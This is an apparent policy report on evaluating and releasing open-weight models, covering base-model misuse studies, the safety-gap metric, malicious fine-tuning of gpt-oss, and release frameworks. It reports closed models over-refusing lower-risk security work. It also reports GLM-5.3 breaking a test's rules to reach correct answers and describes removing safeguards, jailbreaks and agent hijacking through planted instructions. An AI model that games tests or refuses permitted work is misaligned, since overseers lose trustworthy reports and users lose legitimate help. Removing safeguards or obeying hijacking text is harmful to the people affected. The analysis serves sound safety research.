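Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested that assumption on five base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibits, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. They asked the models each question directly, then again after a prompt containing three worked examples. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. For comparison, they fine-tuned the chat version of each model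 on harmful data and asked it the same questions.

| Model | Base model, asked directly | Base model, shown examples | Chat version, fine-tuned on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama-2-13b | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2-7b | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM-7b | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Given examples and no additional training, all five base models scored higher than the chat versions that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

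The averages overstate how harmful some replies were. Clarity and factual accuracy count as much as relevance, so a clear, accurate refusal scores well. Llama-2-70b averaged 3.29 when given an existing prompt designed to make base models behave like helpful assistants, even though its relevance score was 1.22, meaning it mostly refused or went off topic. The detail score is a better guide. For Llama-2-70b, it was 2.02 when the model was asked directly and 3.30 after the harmful examples. GPT-4 is also not a reliable judge of whether instructions for a crime would work, so the study is evidence that base models will give specific, relevant answers but doesn't show that the answers are correct.

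The models date from 2023. Developers now often include instruction-style text in pretraining, as OpenLLM-France did with Luciole, so newer base models probably need less help to follow a request. Testers should still give a base model examples, or a short round of instruction tuning, before they record what it can do.

### Accuracy times compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, reduce the comparison in the third step to one number. They work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and have published their software for others to use. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

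accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests it helps with. Dombrowski and colleagues generated these requests, which cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A better test would give the model realistic harmful requests and compare its answers with an expert's, but they know of no such test and think publishing one could be dangerous.

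The safety gap is the difference between the product after someone removes the safeguards and the product before. Suppose a model answers 65% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests, and that removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% without changing its knowledge:

| Version | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.0325 |
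| Safeguards removed | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.6175 |
| Safety gap | | | about 0.59 |

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, in all but the largest model, also suppressed the internal signal for refusal. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%.

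The gap between scores with and without safeguards therefore grows with model size. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95%, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Scores with safeguards in place stayed roughly flat, mostly below 0.05, so a developer that tested only the released versions would have seen no increase in danger from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern. The team has not tested other families, or models with tamper-resistant safeguards.

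Guessing gets 25% of the knowledge questions right, so a model that knows nothing but complies with 95% of requests still scores 0.24. The product also ignores how well a model writes. Fine-tuning away the safeguards cut the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in bigger models. Suppressing the refusal signal did little damage. A model may also be worse at answering dangerous requests than its multiple-choice score suggests, in which case the product overstates the risk.

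A small gap can also mean that a model had little protection to lose. Llama-3.3-70B complied with far more harmful requests than its siblings before anyone altered it, so its gap is smaller, but it is no safer. In the extreme case of a base model, if a few examples in the prompt already bring compliance to 95%, removing safeguards changes almost nothing and the gap is close to zero, but the product is still 0.62. Developers should therefore report the second product for base models, not the gap. Refusal training lowers only the first product, while pretraining filters can lower both because they reduce accuracy.

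### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The best-documented worst-case evaluation is the one OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but not enough money to build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. They then trained it further in each risk domain, using biology tasks with a web browser and hacking contests with a terminal. They used OpenAI's most effective internal methods because they wanted to find the highest capability the model could reach in each domain.

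OpenAI compared the biology version with its closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
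| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it always refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it did better on them than human experts. It fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

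The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking contests rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and tool use. gpt-oss had also never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results.

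Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering gpt-oss's pretraining data had helped. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from the data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing requests, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model with similar general ability, but its biology data had not been halved. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability predicted, so halving the data had no visible effect.

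This result does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document their keyword list caught. OpenAI kept half of the biology data, and a model can learn a fact from that half. o4-mini is also an imperfect control, because it is not a copy of the same model trained on unfiltered data. The result still suggests that developers should measure the effect of a modest reduction in biology text before counting it as a safeguard.

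METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to give clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but not which scores would have stopped the release.

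OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions that its staff could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR notes one excluded case that matters for any open model, in which a biology start-up with a bigger budget than the imagined attacker's retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

The small gains from extra training may not carry over to base models. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning. A base model has had none, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 shows how far a company can take an existing base model with more reinforcement learning. A developer with both versions will learn more about the base model's maximum capabilities by removing the safeguards from the post-trained one. If it publishes the base model first, as OpenEuroLLM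 did with Prelude 9B, it has to do some post-training privately to find out what others could train the model to do.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes the evidence behind the decision. It ran its own tests on weapons knowledge, hacking and general misuse, including harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access:

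- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking abilities.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions performed about as well as existing open models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

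Thinking Machines' fine-tuning was narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training for compliance but no further training to strengthen biology or hacking skills, so its result is closer to a safety-gap measurement than to an estimate of the model's maximum dangerous capability. It also states its conclusions without scores, which makes them harder to check than OpenAI's. However, it used outside testers for more kinds of harm, and it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores would miss.

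### Marginal risk and small increments

Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. The reasoning is sound for a single release. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one denies researchers and businesses its benefits and barely slows an attacker.

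Small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases. Suppose, for illustration, that every new model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the best open model before it, and developers regard three points as too little to matter. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher than the one before the series began, although each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

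The open models that a new release is compared against have improved quickly. In August 2025, all versions of gpt-oss failed the simulated network attacks. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The tests differ, so they don't measure the rate of progress. But a developer with a model as good at hacking as GLM 5.3 can now say that publishing it adds nothing to what is already public, which would have been false a year earlier.

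The answer also depends on which models a developer compares with. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported an estimate by the UK's AISI that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Almost any open release looks unremarkable next to the best closed models, but it can pose more risk than a closed model with the same test scores, because a company can monitor a closed model's users and cut them off.

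Comparisons with open models are also skewed when only some of the models are fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues could not afford to fine-tune each competing model, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, an error that favored caution in OpenAI's decision. A developer that removed the safeguards from its competitors' models but not from its own would make its own model look too safe.

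Fixed limits would stop small steps from accumulating unnoticed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger measures. It recommends more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Fixed limits, however, work only if developers keep to them after a competitor has crossed one. The marginal-risk argument then favours everyone else following, and a developer that holds back bears a commercial cost even though the dangerous ability is still available elsewhere. A company acting alone can use a fixed limit to avoid being the first to cross it, but it cannot stop others from doing so.

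### How few developers publish these tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, against tampering. The other nine may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no results to examine.

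Earlier disclosures were also limited. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief test of how Qwen2.5 handled requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

In the most recent count, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they propose in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication. One family met all four, and most met none.

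Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may miss real dangers and may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on ordinary tests. Standardising the tests is difficult because there are many ways to alter a model. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, but merging two models or compressing one to run on smaller machines can also weaken safety. Testers cannot try every combination, and nobody yet knows which ones are redundant.

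### How much testing is enough

Most open models are small or well behind the leaders, so a multimillion-dollar fine-tuning study of each would make little sense. Proportional evaluation matches the effort to the likely risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026) gives a general account of this approach and compares methods by their burden and effectiveness. An evaluation is not worth considering if a less burdensome one would be as informative. Testers begin with light methods. They move to heavier ones, such as realistic tasks with longer running times and tool access, if the results are inconclusive, suggest a higher risk, or reach the top of the scale, where the test can no longer distinguish between models.

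For a base model, a light first stage could be knowledge questions with a few solved examples in the prompt. If a small model scores near chance in several question formats, its developer could reasonably stop there for that subject. Using several formats matters because the first public TAR model seemed to lack the knowledge in the standard format but not in a chat. If the model scores well, the developer could give it basic instruction tuning and compare it with open models tuned the same way. Only models that come close to the best open ones or to a fixed limit would then need training aimed at raising dangerous abilities, with outside review.

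Deciding when to stop testing is difficult. The *Science* article gives considerable weight to continuing until testers are adequately confident in their estimate, but treats how to weigh an evaluation's informative value against its burden as an unsolved problem. Open release makes stopping early riskier, because the developer has to allow for training methods that do not yet exist.

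## Whether to align before release or leave it to users

A developer that has finished a worst-case evaluation and can accept what a determined attacker could do with its model still has to decide which version to publish. The choice makes little difference to the attacker, but it matters to others, such as a company building an app, a school setting up a tutor, or someone who downloads a model and starts typing. Some developers train a model to behave well before they release it. Others publish the base model and expect the people who build on it to add whatever rules they need.

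### Four ways to publish

A developer can publish only the base model, only a post-trained version, both, or neither.

| Option | Example | What people outside the company get |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | Prelude 9B, until its post-trained version appears | A model they can shape freely, with no refusals and no chat ability |
| Post-trained version only | gpt-oss | A working assistant, but no copy from before post-training |
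| Both | Ling-3.0 | Either starting point |
| Neither | Claude Mythos Preview | Whatever access the developer grants |

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can build working cyberattacks on its own. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws before attackers had anything similar.

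Publishing nothing is the only option a developer can fully reverse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing and launched the model in August, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A developer that publishes only the base or only the aligned version can also add the other later.

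### The case for leaving alignment to others

In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics invited more than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups to the Columbia Convening, a meeting on what openness should mean for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) reports the results. It lists as a point of controversy whether developers should align a model in an extra training step before releasing it openly, and gives arguments from both sides without choosing between them.

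The case for releasing a base model without aligning it rests on four claims: people want models with different values, researchers need unaltered models, alignment narrows what a model writes, and users can remove safety training anyway.

Basdevant and colleagues report the view that there is no "one true correct alignment" and that people need a variety of models to make room for all cultures and worldviews. The Convening's participants agreed that developers train too many models mainly on English. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists among the benefits of open weights the ability to adapt models to regional contexts and to languages that large companies neglect.

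The concern about whose values a model carries applies to developers in any country. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Graham Webster of Stanford University observes that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A Chinese developer's alignment may therefore include political limits that a user in Brazil has no reason to want. VentureBeat (2025) reported that some early testers of OpenAI's gpt-oss also complained of possible geopolitical bias.

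This argument is convincing for politics, religion, or how frankly a chatbot should talk about alcohol. It is much weaker for instructions on making a nerve agent, which hardly anyone adapting a model for legitimate purposes needs. It is a better argument for keeping the developer's alignment narrow than for leaving alignment out. Base models are also not neutral, because they pick up leanings from web text, as Tice and colleagues found.

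Whether alignment narrows a model's output is disputed. Basdevant and colleagues report that some people argue training on users' preferences involves no tradeoff between safety and usefulness, while other developers say it makes a model's writing less diverse and its view of the world narrower. Both could be right about different parts of the training. Preference training pushes a model towards the style of answer that raters liked, which may suit customer service better than fiction. Refusal training teaches a model not to answer requests on certain subjects, and it can make the model refuse too much.

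*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 430 requests to write proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a security flaw is real. Five of the seven closed models refused every request, including 157 that the researchers rated as lower-risk. Another closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused more of the lower-risk requests (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). GPT-5.6 Terra separated the two groups best, refusing 6 of the 157 lower-risk requests, but it refused only 35 of the 273 higher-risk ones. The researchers recorded one attempt per task, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that even the leading companies cannot yet get a model to refuse dangerous security work and help with the rest. Some people who adapt an open model for security work would rather start with a model that has no refusals than inherit refusals like these.

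The claim about removal is correct for attackers. Basdevant and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety researchers had found current alignment methods useless against a malicious actor who has the weights, and later tests of tamper resistance have not changed this conclusion much. But alignment may still be useful to people who don't want to remove it.

### Research access and the gpt-oss conversion

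Researchers value base models because they write more varied text and show what a model learned from its data before its developer changed its behavior. Basdevant and colleagues say that access to pretrained weights can open new lines of research into models' inner workings, and that aligned weights are useful for testing how well safety methods hold up. Researchers need both versions of a model to find out what alignment changed.

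OpenAI released gpt-oss only in its post-trained form. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also works at Meta, released gpt-oss-20b-base, a modified version of the smaller model that mostly continues text the way a base model does. VentureBeat reported that the modified model gave a wider range of responses, including instructions that the original would refuse to give. It could also reproduce passages from copyrighted books word for word, and did so for three of the six excerpts Morris tried.

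The model still showed some effects of OpenAI's training. It sometimes answered like a polite chatbot when the prompt was formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and it could still do reasoning tasks, though less well. Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's pattern of predictions "with some error", not its original weights.

OpenAI withheld its base model, but the public still got something close to one. Morris's version may be good enough for a hobbyist who wants unconstrained text, but it is a poor substitute for a researcher who wants to know what OpenAI's post-training changed. It is the post-trained model with a further modification, and only OpenAI has the original base model. An aligned-only release therefore hinders careful researchers more than it hinders people who want the refusals gone.

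The case also shows that two of the arguments for publishing only a base model are in tension. One is that safety training is trivial to undo, and the other is that it seriously hinders people who want a model without it. The easier the training is to undo, the less an aligned release hinders them, except in research that needs the exact original weights.

### The case for aligning first

People who want developers to align a model before release also argue that most users never modify a model, that accidents are more common than attacks, that many people who adapt models lack the means to align them, and that whatever the developer builds in carries over to derivative models.

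The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer can no longer track its model once the weights are public, so it is hard to check how many users modify it. It is plausible that most do not. Fine-tuning takes data, hardware and some skill, and many people use open models through an app or hosted service that gives them no access to the weights. These people get whatever behaviour someone else has put in.

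The claim is a weaker argument against base models than it first seems. Someone who wants a chatbot is unlikely to keep using a base model that responds to a question with more questions, and will switch to a version that somebody has tuned. Their safety then depends on who tuned it and how carefully, so the abilities of the people who adapt models matter more than the habits of ordinary users.

Basdevant and colleagues report the argument that the right safety layer depends on the harm, and that alignment protects against accidental harms but not intentional ones. Accidental harms include a chatbot encouraging a person in crisis to harm themselves, or a tutor producing sexual material for a child.

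Post-training can also protect users from other people. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in text such as an email so that an AI agent reading it carries them out. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted 31 publicly known hijacking texts in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood an automated search for new attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so this resistance came with the weights. A base model has not been trained to follow its user's instructions over other text, so an agent built on one starts without this protection.

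Even if accidents are far more common than attacks, they may not do more harm in total. For a small model that knows little about weapons or hacking, accidents are probably the main concern, and alignment deals with them fairly well. But if a model can write working exploits, a few attacks could do more harm than many bad answers. The argument from accidents is therefore weaker for more capable models, where the decision matters most.

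A company that has just pretrained a large model can usually manage proper safety training and testing, but a two-person start-up adapting that model often can't. If the start-up trains the model only to be helpful, the result can score worse on harmfulness than the base model, as Mistral-7B's instruction-tuned version did.

A developer that doesn't align its model could still reduce this problem by publishing materials that help others align it. Basdevant and colleagues list the components of a model that a developer can open, including preference datasets and the weights of reward models. They think that sharing reward models would make it easier for people to use safer models. People who adapt the model can also put a separate filter around it. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in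 plain language. Releasing a base model with such tools is more responsible than releasing the weights alone. But someone adapting the model in a hurry can ignore the tools, whereas refusals already in the weights work without any effort.

Defaults spread from a released model to its derivatives, which is an argument for both sides. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications rest on a few open models, a bias or weakness in one model can cause many of them to fail in the same way. This is a strong reason to correct flaws before release. But a developer's political opinions and alignment mistakes spread in the same way, which is what people who want a variety of values fear. Refusals spread less reliably than other traits, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

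### How the arguments fare for different users

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different people. Four types of user are worth separating.

| Type of user | With only a base model | With only an aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, who take a model or app as it comes | Depend on whoever tunes it | Have refusals that work unless someone changes the model |
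| Small adapters, such as start-ups, schools and hobbyists | Have to add safety training themselves | Inherit refusals, but may weaken them by fine-tuning |
| Researchers | Can study the model before alignment | Cannot compare before and after |
| Well-resourced teams | Can do their own post-training from a clean start | Have to work around another company's choices |

Ordinary users gain least from a base model. Most won't train a model to match their values, so they can only choose between finished models that other people have made. That choice could still be valuable, and base models help to create it, but only if someone turns them into finished models that ordinary users can use.

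An ordinary user who wants to cause harm may not have the skill to remove safety training, but one skilled person can remove it and share the resulting model with everyone else. Safety training still stops people who don't look for such a copy, or who act on impulse and give up when the model refuses, but not those willing to spend an evening searching for one.

Size is also a partial obstacle to misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* holds that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A model with seven billion parameters, stripped of its safeguards, can run on a good home computer. One in the class of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with around three trillion, cannot, so its users would need someone to host it for them. The obstacle will shrink as hardware gets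 cheaper and small models get better.

The best reason to align a model before release is that small developers can adapt it but often cannot adequately test their changes. They also serve ordinary users, who have no way of knowing whether an app was built carefully. An aligned version gives these developers a sensible starting point, though they still have to test the model again after fine-tuning, whoever is legally responsible for the result.

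The best reason to publish a base model is that researchers can study it. They are few, but what they learn about memorisation, bias and the effects of alignment is useful to everyone else. Much of their research is about safety, so it would be a mistake to give their needs little weight for safety's sake.

Well-resourced teams can work with either an aligned model or a base model. A large bank or software company has the staff to do its own post-training and would often rather start from the base, as Xiaomi did when it used more computing for reinforcement learning on MiMo. A hostile team with similar resources can remove an aligned model's alignment, and Wang and colleagues' study of misuse suggests that a base model will answer harmful questions when the prompt contains a few examples.

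No single version serves all four groups, so the best-supported choice for a developer that can afford post-training is to publish both the base model and a post-trained version. Once the post-trained version is public, the base model adds little for an attacker, who can already remove the safeguards from a more capable model. Releasing a post-trained version when the base model is already public can help attackers more, because post-training also improves the model's answers.

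Some developers lack the resources for good post-training. A university group with a small model could reasonably publish only the base version, with a clear warning and whatever safety data it has. A poorly trained chat version might do more harm, because ordinary users would take it for a finished product.

### Ling-3.0 and the order of release

In August 2026, Ant Group published the post-trained versions of two models before the base versions, which was a sensible order. 智东西 reports that Ling-3.0-flash became available on 24 July and that Ant published its post-trained weights on 7 August. The smaller Ling-3.0-tiny followed on 11 August. Ant released the base versions of both on 20 August. By then, anyone who wanted a ready-made assistant already had one, so Ant could aim the base models at people who meant to train them.

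Ant recommended the smaller base for university teaching, studying how models behave, and reinforcement learning research on a tight budget. It suggested the larger one as a foundation for specialised models in finance, medicine, scientific research and industry.

Under these recommendations, a small medical software company may still choose the base model because Ant recommends it for medicine, tune it on clinical text, and skip the safety work despite Ant's warnings. Publishing both versions gives such a company a safer option, but the company may not choose it. The developer can help by saying on the base model's page which version suits which kind of user, and by making the aligned version easier to find than the base model.

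OpenEuroLLM did the opposite with Prelude 9B, releasing the base model before an aligned version. Until the aligned version appears, anyone who wants a Prelude chatbot has to make one or use someone else's. These unofficial versions can stay in use after the official one appears. The danger is small with a nine-billion-parameter model, but the gap between releases would be harder to justify for a much stronger one.

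### A post-trained model that refused almost nothing

Instruction training and safety training are separate, and a developer can do one with very little of the other. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model trained to follow instructions, on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both good and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

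CAISI's testers wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). It refused none of the ten practical exploit-building tasks they set it, which stated no malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models they tested but much more often than the American ones.

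These findings suggest that GLM-5.2 had learned to react to stated intentions. It would refuse a person who announced a crime but do the same technical work for someone who didn't mention the reason. This will prevent some impulsive misuse, but it will not stop a criminal who leaves out the motive.

This behaviour may be justified, because defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw needs fixing, and a model can't tell from the task alone whether it is helping an attacker or a defender. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can update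 its defences.

The comparison with closed models also makes Z.ai's training look worse than it was. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights alone. Those filters could make a large difference. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on biology tasks, the provider's filter accounted for more refusals than the model did in most combinations of model and software. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 as thoroughly as American companies train their models, the published weights would have refused more, but probably not as much as those companies' products do.

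Z.ai could still have done better. Its next model, GLM-5.3, was no more cautious. *CyberDualEval* found that it never refused to write proof-of-concept or exploit code, and The Straits Times reports that it refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security company Irregular. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Other open models were not much stricter. In *CyberDualEval*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash refused five times and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times.

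Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, although it later helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. People choosing between models cannot rely on the label "instruction-tuned" on a model's page as a sign of safety. For someone who wants help with an attack, an instruction-trained model that rarely refuses is easier to use than its base model because it follows plain requests. A developer that publishes such a model loses the main benefit of aligning before release.

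### Removing knowledge and leaving conduct to others

The distinction that Siddiqui and colleagues draw between capability control and alignment suggests a way to divide the work. The developer sets the few limits that should apply to everybody, since it is the only one able to do so before the weights are public. The people who deploy the model settle most questions of conduct, because they know who will use it and what for. Applied to a release, the division might look like this:

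1. The developer chooses a short list of subjects, such as making human pathogens more lethal, in which no public copy should have detailed skill.
2. It keeps these subjects out of the model during pretraining and runs a worst-case evaluation to see whether that worked.
3. It publishes the base model, along with a post-trained version that has modest defaults. This version refuses openly harmful requests, treats people in distress with care, and ignores instructions hidden in documents.
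4. It leaves tone, politics, permitted subjects and professional rules to adapters, and gives them its safety data and tests.

The plan fits the evidence better than either fully aligning the model before release or leaving alignment entirely to users. Knowledge filtered out of training data has stayed out of models through far more fine-tuning than it takes to remove refusals, and this protection is already present in the base model. Small developers who adapt the model without safety training do less damage if it never learned the worst material. Researchers get a nearly unaltered model, and the developer imposes its values only where few people disagree with them.

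Filtering has several weak points, and hacking is the most serious. Almost nobody needs a public model's help to enhance a pathogen, but defenders need to write exploits, and Moonshot's model was still good at hacking after partial filtering. For hacking, the developer has to either leave the ability in and rely on refusals that others can remove, or not publish the weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that controlling a model through its data also depends on finding and removing almost every document that contributes to the unwanted ability. Nobody yet has a dependable way to trace an ability back to particular documents. If the ability survives, retraining on a corrected corpus does little good after release, because people will already have the first version. The developer also can't stop a user from supplying the missing material, or a strong model from working it out.

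Many harms, such as convincing scams, harassment and encouragement of self-harm, require no specialist knowledge that a filter could remove from the training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a similar problem with labels on AI-generated content. A company that runs its own model can mark everything it produces, but someone with the weights can remove the marking, which makes fake images and disinformation harder to trace. Conduct training is the only protection against most of these harms that comes with the weights, and it protects only people who use the model unmodified. A developer that followed the first two steps but published only the base model would have no safeguard against any of these harms.

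The two halves of the plan can also conflict, because filtering sometimes makes later safety training harder, as the studies of toxic text found. Rathi and Radford's medical filter made it easier, so filtering out a short list of technical subjects should do little harm to later alignment. Removing unpleasant text more broadly could make alignment harder for people who adapt the model.

Hardly anyone who builds on a model wants it to ignore instructions, and adapters can't easily fix this behavior. The Straits Times reports that Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers by breaking the rules of the test. A start-up may not notice such a failure, because the model would still pass a test that checks only the final answers. Training a model to follow instructions and report honestly is therefore work for the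 developer to do before release, at least for the post-trained version, while adapters can handle the questions on which people differ.

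## Deciding how far to open access

A developer still has to decide how much access the scores from a worst-case evaluation justify. If it sets the rules after seeing the scores, it will be tempted to call any result acceptable, because it has already paid for the training and its customers are waiting. Two published schemes from late 2026 set the rules in advance. DeepSeek's policy, dated December, compares a new model with existing models. A framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November bases the decision on how much harm a release could do and how much of that harm society could absorb.

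### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. It covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek rates each area separately and ignores overall benchmark rankings, so a model that is mediocre in general can still reach the top level for hacking. The Chinese technology site IT之家 sets out the levels:

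| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None beyond those for ordinary release |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A red-line analysis, strict risk mitigation, explicit approval and a test without guardrails. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
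| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

DeepSeek tests candidates for open release with its service-level protections switched off. It also approves each channel separately. Exame notes that permission to offer a model on the website or through the API does not authorise publishing the files. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and remaining risk is what is left after DeepSeek's mitigations. If DeepSeek cannot show the margin between the two at L3, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

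The new policy is a marked change for DeepSeek. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing V3.2 without mentioning safety testing in the model's documentation. As recently as July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. DeepSeek says the new policy does not close any existing model.

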